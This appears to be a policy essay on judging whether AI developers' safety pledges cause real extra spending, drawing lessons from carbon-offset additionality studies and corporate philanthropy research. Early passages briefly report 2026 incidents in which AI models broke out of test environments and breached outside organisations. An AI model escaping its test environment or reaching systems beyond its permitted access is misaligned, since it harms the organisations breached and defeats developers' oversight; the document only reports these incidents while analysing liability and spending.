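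On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A court may reject these allegations, but other developers can already see which precautions the state thinks a company should take, and a cautious one may improve its test environments before any ruling.

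A general duty of this kind makes it hard to tell how much safety spending the law compels. SB 53 gives developers a list of requirements, but a company facing a nuisance claim doesn't know which safeguards a court will consider adequate. Some developers may spend more than a court would have demanded, to protect themselves from liability. An assessor who counted only AI laws such as SB 53 would then underestimate how much spending the law compels and give too much credit to pledges.

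Insurers and customers can add to the legal pressure on developers. An insurer can charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, if it tests dangerous models on a poorly isolated network. A bank can write security standards into its contract with a developer and demand compensation if the developer leaks the bank's data. The terms that frontier developers have agreed to are mostly confidential, so it is hard to say how much safety work results from them.

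The pressure has limits. An insurer has little reason to care about losses above its maximum payout, and Anthropic has warned investors that insurance might not cover a catastrophe at all. A bank's contract protects the bank, but an organisation that a runaway model breaks into may have no contract with the developer. It would then have to sue, and could recover no more than the developer can pay.

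Recent AI laws have done little to make such lawsuits easier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, several states' proposals shifted from liability toward transparency. SB 53 lost liability provisions before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's SB 315. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably explains more of the work on breaches, where the victim can identify the developer, than of the work on dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone.

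### Spending after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during testing, and the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI paused some training after its own incident and said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to step in when models misbehave. The timing of these changes is a rough test of what caused them.

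Both companies had made safety pledges well before the summer, so the pledges alone can't explain why spending rose when it did, but a conditional pledge could. A pledge to stop training whenever safeguards prove inadequate may cost a company nothing for years and then require an expensive pause after a breach. To credit the pause to the pledge, an assessor would need to know that its conditions had been met and that managers had acted on them.

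Fear of liability could also have prompted the first changes. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, too late to have caused them, but a company's lawyers would have seen the risk of a lawsuit immediately. SB 53 is a less likely cause. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training or evaluation, so OpenAI evidently didn't think the law already required this. Any such monitoring it did in August probably exceeded what SB 53 required, though perhaps not what a court would require under older law.

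Some of Anthropic's changes look like work to win back customers' trust. Reliability and privacy matter a lot to businesses that use Claude, but they have little to do with stopping a model from escaping a test. Security work could serve both purposes. Both companies also had investors to consider because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. If the 150 engineers each cost $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), Anthropic redirected $75 million of work a year. It was already paying their salaries, though, so it mainly gave up the product work they would otherwise have done.

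OpenAI's pause is just as ambiguous. Pausing training delays future products, which suggests the company took the problem seriously. But continuing to train in an environment that models could escape might have led to another breach, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too.

More detailed records could distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic's engineers mostly worked on products that customers use and returned to their old teams once sales recovered, the most likely motive would be repairing the commercial damage. If they rebuilt internal test environments that no customer sees, fear of liability or the leaders' convictions would be more plausible. Minutes from the first meetings after the breach might show whether anyone mentioned a pledge. Evidence about liability is harder to get because companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential.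 However, California's lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over other internal documents.

Comparing companies would also help show why they changed their practices. Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Similar changes at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would suggest that the cause was their shared exposure to courts and customers rather than any one company's pledge. The comparison would be imperfect because all three signed the Seoul commitments and the incidents differed in severity.

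### Laws that developers helped to shape

Excluding all legally required work may seem unfair to companies that supported the laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the governor signed it, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and companies' voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to copy. If the law would have failed without this help, the companies deserve credit for part of what it achieves.

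Developers also helped make these laws less demanding. Winshell reported that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Illinois lawmakers amended their bill, partly in response to Anthropic's concerns, to clarify what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Those changes may simply have made the audits workable. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, though it isn't clear who asked for that. In Colorado, xAI sued over a broader AI law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

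A company's compliance costs are a poor measure of how much its lobbying raised or lowered safety spending. Suppose a law makes each of five developers spend an extra $20 million a year on safety, or $100 million in total. If one company's support raised the law's chance of passing from 60% to 70%, it added an expected $10 million a year, most of it spent by its rivals. If its lobbying also delayed the law by a year, the delay would prevent $100 million in safety spending, equal to ten years of the expected gain.

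Assessors could record a company's influence on safety laws separately and leave it out of the total for a pledge of compute or money. If they gave no credit for it, companies would have a reason to oppose good laws, because spending stops counting toward a pledge once a law requires it. For example, if California adopts the monitoring rule that OpenAI requested, OpenAI's own monitoring will stop counting, but the separate record could still credit the company for helping to extend the rule to its competitors.

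## What carbon offsets show about estimating a counterfactual

Nobody has much experience estimating what an AI company would have spent on safety without a pledge. Carbon offset regulators have faced a similar problem since the mid-2000s. They have had to decide whether the owners of thousands of projects would have gone ahead without outside money, and researchers have since checked many of those decisions.

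A carbon offset is a payment to cut greenhouse gas emissions in one place so that the buyer can emit more in another. Suppose the law limits a German factory to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The factory buys 10 credits from an Indian wind farm, each representing one tonne avoided, and emits 110 tonnes. If the owner built the wind farm only because it could sell credits, and its power replaces coal power that would have emitted 10 tonnes, the world's total emissions are the same as if the factory had kept to its limit. But if the owner would have built the wind farm anyway, those 10 tonnes would have been avoided without the credits, and the factory's extra 10 tonnes are a net increase.

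A wasted subsidy does less harm than a wasted offset. A government that gives a grant to a wind farm that didn't need one loses the money, but nobody gets permission to pollute in return. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) stressed this difference in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, their study of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the world's largest offset programme. The CDM was created under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and let rich countries meet part of their emission targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries, over half of them from hydropower and wind.

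### How the CDM tested projects

A project's owner had to convince the national government, an accredited auditor and the Clean Development Mechanism's Executive Board that the project was additional. Cames, Harthan and colleagues reviewed the tests of additionality for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016).

Over three-quarters of projects used investment analysis. The owner usually calculated the project's annual rate of return without income from credits and compared it with a benchmark. If the return was lower, it was presumed that nobody would have invested without the CDM. Nearly all Chinese wind projects used a benchmark of 8%, which came from government rules of 2002 and 2003. A wind farm with an expected return of 6.5% would therefore pass.

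Owners weren't required to show that credits would lift the return above the benchmark, but most did. Cames and colleagues found that many Chinese wind projects reported that their return with credits would be just over 8%, and very few reported one just under. About 70 projects with low returns assumed credit prices as high as €17. They would have missed the benchmark at €10, the median assumption across the CDM, as would more than half of the Vietnamese hydropower projects in the study. This suggests that some owners chose their assumptions to clear the benchmark, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since owners whose projects fell short may not have applied.

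Investment analysis has a more basic weakness because governments and companies build power stations for reasons other than profit. A state may want a dam for energy security and pay for it even if the return is only 5%. An honest calculation can then still give the wrong answer about whether the dam needed credits.

Under barrier analysis, the owner instead described an obstacle that would stop the project without the CDM, such as unfamiliar technology or difficulty getting a loan. Every investment faces some obstacle, so it was easy to name one but much harder to show that credits would overcome it. For example, an owner who cited the risk of sandstorms would have to explain why the income from credits was enough to make up for it. In 2009 the Board told owners to express barriers as costs wherever money could solve the problem, and to include those costs in the investment analysis. The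 share of projects that relied on barriers alone fell from about 24% before 2010 to 1% or 2% afterwards.

The third test, common practice analysis, compared a project with similar ones nearby, usually as a check on the other two tests. Under rules introduced in 2011, a technology was common practice if more than three comparable plants used it and they made up over 20% of the total. Cames and colleagues thought this test was more objective because it relied on facts about a whole sector rather than an owner's account of one project.

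Even so, owners had a lot of freedom to choose the comparison. In a sample of 30 projects, the owners of 24 compared them only with plants in the same province or another area smaller than the country. The rules also excluded other CDM projects from the count, so if every new wind farm in a country applied for credits, wind power could never count as common practice there, even with more than half of the market.

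### How many of the credits were real

Cames and colleagues concluded that 85% of the projects they covered, and 73% of the credits those projects could supply from 2013 to 2020, had a low likelihood of representing emissions cuts that were additional and not overestimated. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits had a high likelihood. These percentages are based on expert judgments about types of project, not on investigations of individual projects for cheating.

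Calel and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits. They looked for registered farms that were bigger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than an unregistered farm built in the same state and year. If an investor was willing to build the worse farm without credits, somebody would very likely have built the better one without them too.

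One registered wind farm, in Jangi, Gujarat, had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. In the same year, a company built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without credits, on a less windy site three miles further from the nearest substation. The Jangi farm was one of 257 registered farms with at least one inferior neighbor built without credits, and together they received 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. The share of credits that went to farms that didn't need them could be higher, because some of the other 219 registered farms may not have needed credits either.

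The method assumes that a bigger, windier and better connected farm is more profitable, but a registered farm could have had a hidden disadvantage, such as trouble borrowing money. To test for this, Calel and colleagues compared farms within the same village and farms with turbines from the same manufacturer, among other checks. They calculated that a hidden factor would overturn the result only if it matched the difference between projects that needed offset money and projects that didn't almost perfectly.

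They also found that handing out the credits by lottery would have wasted fewer of them. Part of their explanation is that Indian authorities wanted the projects that contributed most to national development. These tended to be large wind farms in good locations, which needed help the least.

Forest projects are harder to judge because their credits depend on a forecast of how many trees people would otherwise have cut down. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic controls to study 26 project sites in six countries. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unprotected areas, chosen so that its past deforestation closely matches the project site's. Researchers use later deforestation in the mix to estimate what the site would have lost without the project. Suppose a project forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares and lost 300.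 It would claim to have saved 700. If the synthetic control lost 400 hectares over the same period, the project really saved about 100.

Most of the sites had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than claimed. Verra, which certifies many forest credits, hosts a rebuttal on its website, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), according to which the study had serious flaws, including a small sample. Verra had 93 such projects on its register and another 124 on the way, and according to the critique, West and colleagues actually analysed only 24. Verra has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable as a warning against applying the result to every forest project.

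The choice of control areas also affects the result. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, compared West's estimates, from this study and an earlier one, with those of another team that built its control groups differently. Across all the projects each team studied, West's estimates implied that about 8% of the claimed reductions were real, and the other team's implied 42%. For the 26 projects that both teams studied, the figures were 10.5% and 18.5%. Much of the gap therefore came from studying different projects, which gives some support to the complaint about the sample.

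But the two teams often disagreed about individual projects, and the correlation between their estimates was only 0.4. Both sets of estimates are good evidence that the shared projects, taken together, achieved less than a fifth of what they claimed, but much weaker evidence about any single project.

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. The researchers estimated that about 16% of those credits represented real emissions reductions and the other 812 million did not.

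| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | One study, which found no sign that farms with CDM support were less viable without it |
| Forest management in the US | 0% | Two studies of 106 projects |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Two studies of 52 projects |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Russian plants |
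| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Three studies of 48 projects |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | A handful of plants |

The zeros mean researchers found no statistically significant effect, so a small real effect is possible. West also co-wrote the synthesis, so it is less independent of the forest study than it may appear. On the other hand, Probst and colleagues left out some likely sources of exaggeration, such as the risk that a protected forest later burns down.

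One of the cookstove studies was a randomised trial, the most reliable way to estimate a counterfactual. Researchers in India gave efficient stoves to 96 households chosen at random from 187. The households with new stoves did not use significantly less firewood than the others, and 40% of them kept using their old stoves as well.

### Why the tests let so much through

The people who ran the CDM knew less about a project than its owner did. An owner could choose a slightly low estimate of the wind and a slightly high estimate of building costs, and an auditor would find each reasonable. Some owners told researchers that they had prepared one investment analysis for the CDM and another for their lenders. According to Cames and colleagues, the CDM didn't require owners to declare that their information was true.

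Greater openness didn't solve this problem. Fewer than half of the applications sampled in a 2007 review gave detailed figures for costs and revenue, compared with over 80% in the later sample used by Cames and colleagues. Auditors could then check the arithmetic, but they still had no objective way to tell whether the owner would have used the same figures without credits at stake.

The tests also had to screen a bad mix of applicants. The owner of a project that doesn't need credits can treat them as free money, and will apply as long as they cover the cost of the paperwork. A project that does need credits may fail even if it gets them. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer mainly attracts the people the organiser least wants.

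Suppose 100 projects apply and 60 of them are not additional. The test passes 90% of the additional projects and 50% of the others. It approves 36 good projects and 30 bad ones, so if all projects receive the same number of credits, 45% of the credits are bad. Now suppose 80 of the 100 applicants are not additional. The same test approves 18 good projects and 40 bad ones, and 69% of the credits are bad. In general,

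share of bad credits = n × b ÷ (n × b + (1 − n) × g)

where n is the share of applicants that are not additional, b is the share of those that pass, and g is the share of additional projects that pass.

The test is equally accurate in both cases, but its results are much worse in the second because of who applied. To keep bad credits to 10% in the second case while still passing 18 good projects, the test could pass only 2 of the 80 others. A test that relies on the owner's forecasts is unlikely to be that accurate.

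The mix of approved projects can also get worse over time. Suppose the price of credits falls after the first case, and half of the 40 additional projects drop out because they can no longer cover their costs. The 60 that never needed credits stay. Now 18 additional projects and 30 that never needed credits pass the test, so the share of approved projects that never needed credits rises from 45% to 62.5%.

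Something like this happened to the CDM, though not necessarily because of prices. In 2007, projects with no income apart from credits made up about two-thirds of its portfolio, but they were expected to supply less than a quarter of the credits available from 2013 to 2020. Cames and colleagues gave this shift as the main reason the programme's overall quality had not improved, even though many of its rules had.

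Selection can also make a fixed baseline misleading. California's forest programme often compared a project's carbon with the average for forests of the same type in its region. One study reviewed by Probst and colleagues found that land in the programme had already been logged less than average for decades. Its owners could therefore earn credits without changing how they managed their trees.

The most notorious failure involved HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. A tonne of it warms the planet about 14,800 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Destroying it costs money and earns almost nothing apart from credits, so before the CDM, factories in developing countries released it. Projects to destroy the gas were therefore very likely to be additional. Nineteen of them earned 516 million credits, 36% of all CDM credits issued by the end of 2013.

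But the credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. According to Calel and colleagues, earlier research had shown Chinese and Russian factories running overtime to produce more of the gas. Two CDM plants also produced less waste gas during periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Suppose a factory would normally produce 100 tonnes of waste gas but produces 150 to earn more credits, then destroys all of it. It claims credit for all 150 tonnes, although 50 of them would never have existed without the payment. The equipment that destroys the gas is additional, but a third of the credits represent no real reduction in emissions.

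### How the rules have changed

The CDM's Board eventually limited how much waste gas a refrigerant factory could claim credits for, by assuming a low rate of waste and capping the eligible production. Cames and colleagues thought the new method would probably give too few credits. But most factories never used it, because they had stopped claiming credits when demand collapsed.

Many of the CDM's other reforms made it easier for good projects to get approval but did little to keep out bad ones. Cames and colleagues recommended going further and excluding most energy projects, with exceptions for the poorest countries. Some private programmes have since moved in that direction. By November 2024, Verra and the Gold Standard, another certifier, had stopped accepting wind farms in most countries, although a newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, still accepted them. The Integrity Council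 for the Voluntary Carbon Market has also published Core Carbon Principles, which Probst and colleagues drew on for their basic requirements that credits be additional, cautiously estimated, lasting and counted only once.

The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, provides for a successor to the CDM under Article 6.4. It also gives the countries that host projects a reason to check that those projects are additional. Under Kyoto, developing countries had no emission targets, so they lost nothing by selling credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. Under Paris, every country makes a pledge, and a country that sells a reduction can't also count it toward its own target. If it sells 10 million tonnes of reductions that it was relying on to meet its target, it has to find another 10 million tonnes.

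This works only if the country's target is demanding. Cames and colleagues pointed out that a country that will easily beat its target can sell worthless credits and still meet it. The new system will also inherit some of the old one's problems. Calel and colleagues noted that governments agreed in 2021 to let in an estimated 3 billion tonnes of CDM credits.

### What this means for AI safety pledges

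The methods and mistakes of carbon offsetting are more useful here than the numbers, although applying them to AI is an inference. Offset projects earn money for every tonne they claim, while a developer usually gets nothing so direct for an extra hour of safety research. The 16% figure therefore doesn't show that five-sixths of AI safety work would have happened anyway.

Researchers could check offsets because they had many projects to compare and a common unit. In India, they compared 476 wind farms that had credits with 870 that didn't. AI has only a few frontier developers, and nearly all have made some kind of safety pledge. Suppose one developer raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 6% after making a pledge, and its rivals, which have also made pledges, do the same. Comparing them would suggest that the pledge had no effect, but the pledges might have caused all of the growth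 or none of it.

AI safety also has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whether it comes from a stove or a power station. Safety work addresses many different risks, so assessors have no single total to compare with a baseline.

The wind farm method might still work for particular kinds of safety work. In the 2021 working paper that preceded their article, Calel and colleagues suggested using it for innovation grants and other subsidies. It requires some projects that go ahead without support, a clear way to tell which of two projects is more attractive, and data on both. Suppose a large developer with a pledge tests its models for help with cyberattacks. If a smaller company runs the same tests even though it made no such pledge, would lose less from a scandal and sells to less cautious customers, the large developer would probably have run them without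 its pledge.

The weak point in this comparison is that the small company's leaders may worry more about cyberattacks than the large developer's do. With wind farms, it is fairly safe to assume that investors want to make money, so a better site is more attractive to all of them. An assessor of safety spending would need examples from several companies before relying on the result.

A common practice test wouldn't depend on a company's account of its own plans, but the CDM's version would work badly with so few AI developers. If there are five, each one is already 20% of the industry. And if assessors left out every company with a pledge, as the CDM left out its own projects, they might have none left to count. It would be better to include all developers and look at when each one began the safety work.

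Investment analysis would be even less reliable for AI than it was for wind farms. Cames and colleagues warned against drawing confident conclusions from it when income from credits is small compared with the uncertainty in a project's other costs and revenues. A developer's revenue can double within a year, which could easily change its safety budget by more than any pledge would. Investment analysis is more promising for research that brings in almost no money, just as the CDM's strongest cases were projects with no income apart from credits.

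The selection problem applies to safety pledges in almost the same way, since a pledge is easiest to make for a developer that already plans to keep it. As with California's forests, an industry average would be a poor baseline. If the average developer devotes 4% of its compute to safety, one that has long devoted 7% would get credit for 3 percentage points without doing anything new.

Assessors should also avoid the mistake the Indian authorities made. The safety programmes that look most impressive may be large and well-staffed because they protect a product that earns billions.

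HFC-23 credits show the risk of rewarding developers for dealing with problems they can create. Suppose a developer gets credit for each dangerous request that its filters block. It could earn more credit by releasing a model that attracts more dangerous requests, or by making its filters flag harmless ones. A cap on credit would limit the damage, but it would be safer not to use the number of blocked requests as a measure.

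AI developers' safety spending should be easier to assess than carbon offsets in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers. The CDM's Board had thousands of projects to review, many of them small and far away. Assessors could spend months at each AI developer, reading budgets and talking to the people who wrote them. They would still know less than the company's managers, but the gap could be smaller than it was for a wind farm that an auditor assessed mostly from documents.

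A false claim about a safety pledge also usually does less direct harm than a bad offset, because a developer that reports work it would have done anyway doesn't automatically give anyone permission to take an extra risk. The claim is closer to a wasted subsidy, and it may not harm the public at all if nobody relied on the pledge.

That changes if the developer gets something in return. Suppose a regulator limits the compute that companies can use to make their models more capable, but allows one extra unit for every unit of additional safety research. A developer claims 10 units of safety research, 7 of which it had already planned. It gets 10 extra units of compute for only 3 additional units of safety research. Such a rule would need a much stricter test than an ordinary public promise does, and the CDM's record suggests that the regulator shouldn't let the developer supply the baseline.

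## What corporate giving shows about gifts that serve the giver

The owner of an offset project earns money for each credit, so the return is easy to see. A company that gives to charity may also get something back, such as a better reputation or a friendlier legislator, but nobody records it as a payment. AI developers make gifts like this too. Besides funding their own safety research, they have promised money and shares to outside researchers, charities and the public. Economists have studied how corporate gifts serve the companies that make them, and some of their methods could help judge these promises.

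### Whether a gift should cost the giver anything

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners and shouldn't spend the owners' money on social causes. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution more than the law or the company's interests require is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds. He thought only elected governments should do that.

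Friedman had no objection to corporate gifts that pay for themselves. A large employer in a small town might improve the town's amenities because that makes it easier to attract staff or reduces theft and sabotage. He considered such spending "entirely justified" by self-interest and complained only that calling it social responsibility was "hypocritical window dressing", although he couldn't summon much indignation about it.

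A strict count of spending under a safety pledge would exclude most of the gifts Friedman approved of, because the company already had a reason to make them. A pledge is supposed to produce the kind of gifts he opposed, which cost shareholders money. His objection is weaker if the owners agree to the expense. He accepted that people might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good as well as profit, so their investors have had at least some warning of such spending.

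Porter and Kramer (2002), in *The Competitive Advantage of Corporate Philanthropy*, defended gifts that help society while improving the giver's "competitive context", meaning the business environment where it operates. They saw no contradiction between the two aims and argued that a company contributes more to society when its giving is closely linked to that context. A software company that pays for computer science teaching, for example, may know more about what to teach than a charity would, and it can later hire the students. Anthropic has made a similar claim about its own work, writing that public benefit and commercial success are "often strongly synergistic".

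Porter and Kramer may be right that gifts that serve the giver do more good, but that doesn't make them additional. A software company that already understood that funding teaching would help it recruit would probably have done so without a pledge.

The economists Bénabou and Tirole offered three explanations of why companies do good, which *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses as background. In the first, "win-win", good deeds raise profits by attracting customers and staff, or by persuading regulators to treat the company leniently. In the second, "delegated philanthropy", customers, employees or investors give up some money so that the company can do good on their behalf. For example, an AI researcher might accept a lower salary from a developer that gives generously to universities. In the third, managers spend the shareholders' money on causes they personally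 care about.

All three kinds of giving can happen without a pledge. A developer might fund a university's safety research to impress regulators, to satisfy its staff or because its chief executive believes in the work. An assessor therefore shouldn't remove only the first kind from the count. Knowing the motive still helps an assessor judge what might end the gift. A gift meant to impress regulators may stop once they lose interest, while one that depends on the chief executive may stop when that person leaves.

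### Charity and committee seats

Companies rarely admit that they give to charity for political reasons, so Bertrand and colleagues looked for signs of political motives in the timing and destination of grants. They studied grants made from 1998 to 2014 by 324 charitable foundations linked to large American companies. The average foundation gave away nearly $6 million a year.

They combined three sets of public records. Tax returns showed where each foundation's grants went, lobbying reports showed which issues mattered most to the company, and congressional records showed which committees each politician sat on. For each company and House district, they could then count how many of the company's main issues fell under the representative's committees.

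One of their examples is Joe Baca, a California congressman who had a charity named after him in his district. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave it $6,000. Baca was then on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees. The gift looks suspicious, but Walmart gives to many charities, and a single case could easily be a coincidence.

A simple comparison of districts wouldn't show whether a company gives for political reasons either. Bank of America has many employees in New York and may support charities there for their sake. New York's representatives may also want seats on the Financial Services Committee because banking is important to their voters. The bank would then give more in districts represented on the committee even if it had no political motive.

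To deal with this, Bertrand and colleagues looked at how each foundation's giving to each district changed over time. They allowed for changes that affected every foundation's grants to a district, or all of one foundation's grants. If a representative joined a committee that mattered to Walmart but not to other companies, they could check whether Walmart's grants to the representative's district rose more than these broader changes would explain.

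The study found that grants tended to follow committee seats. When its measure of a representative's relevance to a company rose by 1%, the company's charitable grants to the district rose by about 0.04%. Contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), which gives money to election campaigns, rose by about 0.64%. Both kinds of giving also fell when a representative left Congress and recovered as the successor gained seniority.

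Charities with a member of Congress on the board or in another formal role received grants from about five company foundations on average, compared with fewer than 0.1 for other nonprofits. Size, location and type of work explained little of the gap. The evidence on timing was weaker here. In the strictest comparisons, a charity was slightly more likely to get a grant from a company when the politician connected to it sat on committees relevant to that company, but the result was not statistically significant in every version of the test.

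### How much of the giving was political

To estimate the political share of corporate giving, Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all PAC money is political. If all charitable giving were political too, it should respond to committee seats as strongly as PAC money does. If none of it were, it shouldn't respond at all. The political share is therefore the ratio of the two responses:

political share = response of charitable grants ÷ response of PAC contributions = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

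American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the 6.3% share comes to about $1.13 billion, roughly two and a half times what PACs gave to candidates in a year.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 10.4%, and a less strict version of the analysis gives 15.9%. The estimate also assumes that a committee seat makes charitable gifts and campaign contributions more useful to the company by the same proportion. If the seat increased the usefulness of campaign money by twice as much, the political share would double to 12.6%. Bertrand and colleagues also applied a result for foundations to all corporate giving, although companies gave more than two-thirds of the money directly in 2014. They suspected that direct gifts might be more political, because companies don't have to disclose who receives them.

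Some of the pattern may also have a more innocent explanation. A company that lobbies a congresswoman more often after she joins a committee may hear about good charities in her district. The method can't separate such cases from attempts to buy influence or identify which grants were political. It shows only that the grants as a group moved in a way that political interests would explain.

The 6.3% is an estimate of giving for political influence, which is only one of several selfish motives, so the other 93.7% was not necessarily selfless. For example, a grant that helps a company recruit engineers wouldn't follow committee seats, so it would count as non-political even if the company made it purely for profit.

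### What companies get from the recipients

Gifts can also affect what recipients say in public. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied the comments that companies and nonprofits send to American federal agencies about proposed rules. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had donated to it in the previous year. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a recent recipient had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the donor's comments.

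Some nonprofits may change their views for money. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". ProMarket cites Save the Children, which dropped its campaign for a soda tax around the time it received $5 million from PepsiCo.

But a company may also look for nonprofits that already agree with it and help them speak up. Even then, a regulator who doesn't know about the gift may mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support.

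Researchers could test AI safety grants in similar ways. Suppose a state senator becomes chair of a committee considering an AI bill, and a developer then raises its grants to universities in her district from $1 million to $3 million. If its grants elsewhere and other donors' grants in her district stay the same, politics is a plausible explanation. If every donor gives more to the same universities, a more likely explanation is that the universities' research has improved. Researchers could also check whether grants rise after an incident that embarrasses the developer, or whether recipients criticise the developer less often after receiving grants.

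The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Bertrand and colleagues had more than 600,000 combinations of foundation, district and congressional term in their 2020 study, while only a handful of frontier developers make safety grants, so an unusual year at one developer could look like a pattern. A developer may also have good reasons to fund more research on a subject just as legislators take it up, since legislators need advice.

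Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether a pledge made a difference. If a developer timed its grants to influence a bill, it would probably have made them without a pledge. If the timing wasn't unusual, it might still have made the grants to attract staff.

### What AI developers have promised to give

The four commitments in this table differ greatly in size, and only the smallest is reserved entirely for AI safety.

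| Commitment | Amount | Purposes named | Reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | Over $10 million | Independent research on AI safety and security | All of it |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, with no time frame | Similar to those of the 2026 pledge | No stated amount |
| OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | $1 billion over a year | Health, jobs, mental health and "AI resilience" | No stated amount |
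| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, proposed October 2026 | 5% of the company's shares | Effects on workers, perhaps payments to the public | No stated amount |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund's $10 million came from these companies and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum doesn't say how much each gave, so the companies' share could be anything from a small part to nearly all of it. Even the whole fund is small compared with the companies' own research. It is less than 3% of the $356 million that Anthropic, by a rough estimate, spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026.

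The fund's spending includes outside evaluations of frontier models, and developers could use reliable tests themselves. Their contributions to the fund may still be additional. Suppose a $10 million research programme is worth $4 million to each of four developers. None would pay for it alone, because a developer that did would lose $6 million. If they agree to split the cost, each pays $2.5 million and gains $1.5 million. All four act out of self-interest, but without the agreement nobody would have funded the research.

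It is less clear how independently the fund chooses projects. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally ran the fund but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Forum has managed the money itself since then and plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent problems. An industry body may know which problems are urgent, but its members also have an interest in which questions researchers ask.

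The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged $1 billion in grants. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reported that the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, so $1 billion in a year would be about 130 times as much. Compared with 2024, almost all of the pledged money looks additional.

That comparison makes the pledge look more generous than it is, because the foundation is now very rich. In October 2025 OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion. Private foundations in the United States generally have to spend at least 5% of their endowment each year, which would be $6.5 billion for an endowment of that size. The rule may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, and such a large stake may be hard to sell, but $1 billion is a modest sum for an organisation with its wealth.

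The $25 billion pledge sets no date for spending the money, and at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to spend. The foundation made the pledge in the same month that OpenAI finalized an agreement with regulators that made it easier for the company and its investors to profit. The timing suggests that the foundation may have wanted to reassure regulators or the public, but it could also have waited until the agreement settled how much of the company it owned.

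Little of this money is clearly for AI safety. Grants for medical research may save many lives, and grants for workers may help people who lose their jobs to AI, but neither makes a model less likely to escape its developer's control. The closest category is "AI resilience", led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, which covers new challenges from more capable AI. If it received a tenth of the $1 billion, it would have $100 million, ten times the AI Safety Fund's stated minimum. Without a figure for this category, an assessor can't count any of its funding toward a safety pledge.

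Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thought people focused too much on the finances of OpenAI's nonprofit. He said that whether the company's product served humanity mattered just as much. The nonprofit's board controls the company, so it could do more for safety by stopping a dangerous release than by making grants.

### Anthropic's proposed fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth almost $50 billion at the valuation of nearly $1 trillion the company had reached earlier in the year. The National reported that the board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline yet to be announced. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the value rose to $1.5 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, worth $105 billion.

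Anthropic also said that about 20% of its shares would go to the public good. That figure includes its co-founders' earlier pledge to donate 80% of their wealth and a programme that matches employees' donations. The new fund didn't cause the founders' pledge, so at most the 5% and any later additions are new. Friedman would not have objected to the founders' pledge, because they are giving away their own money.

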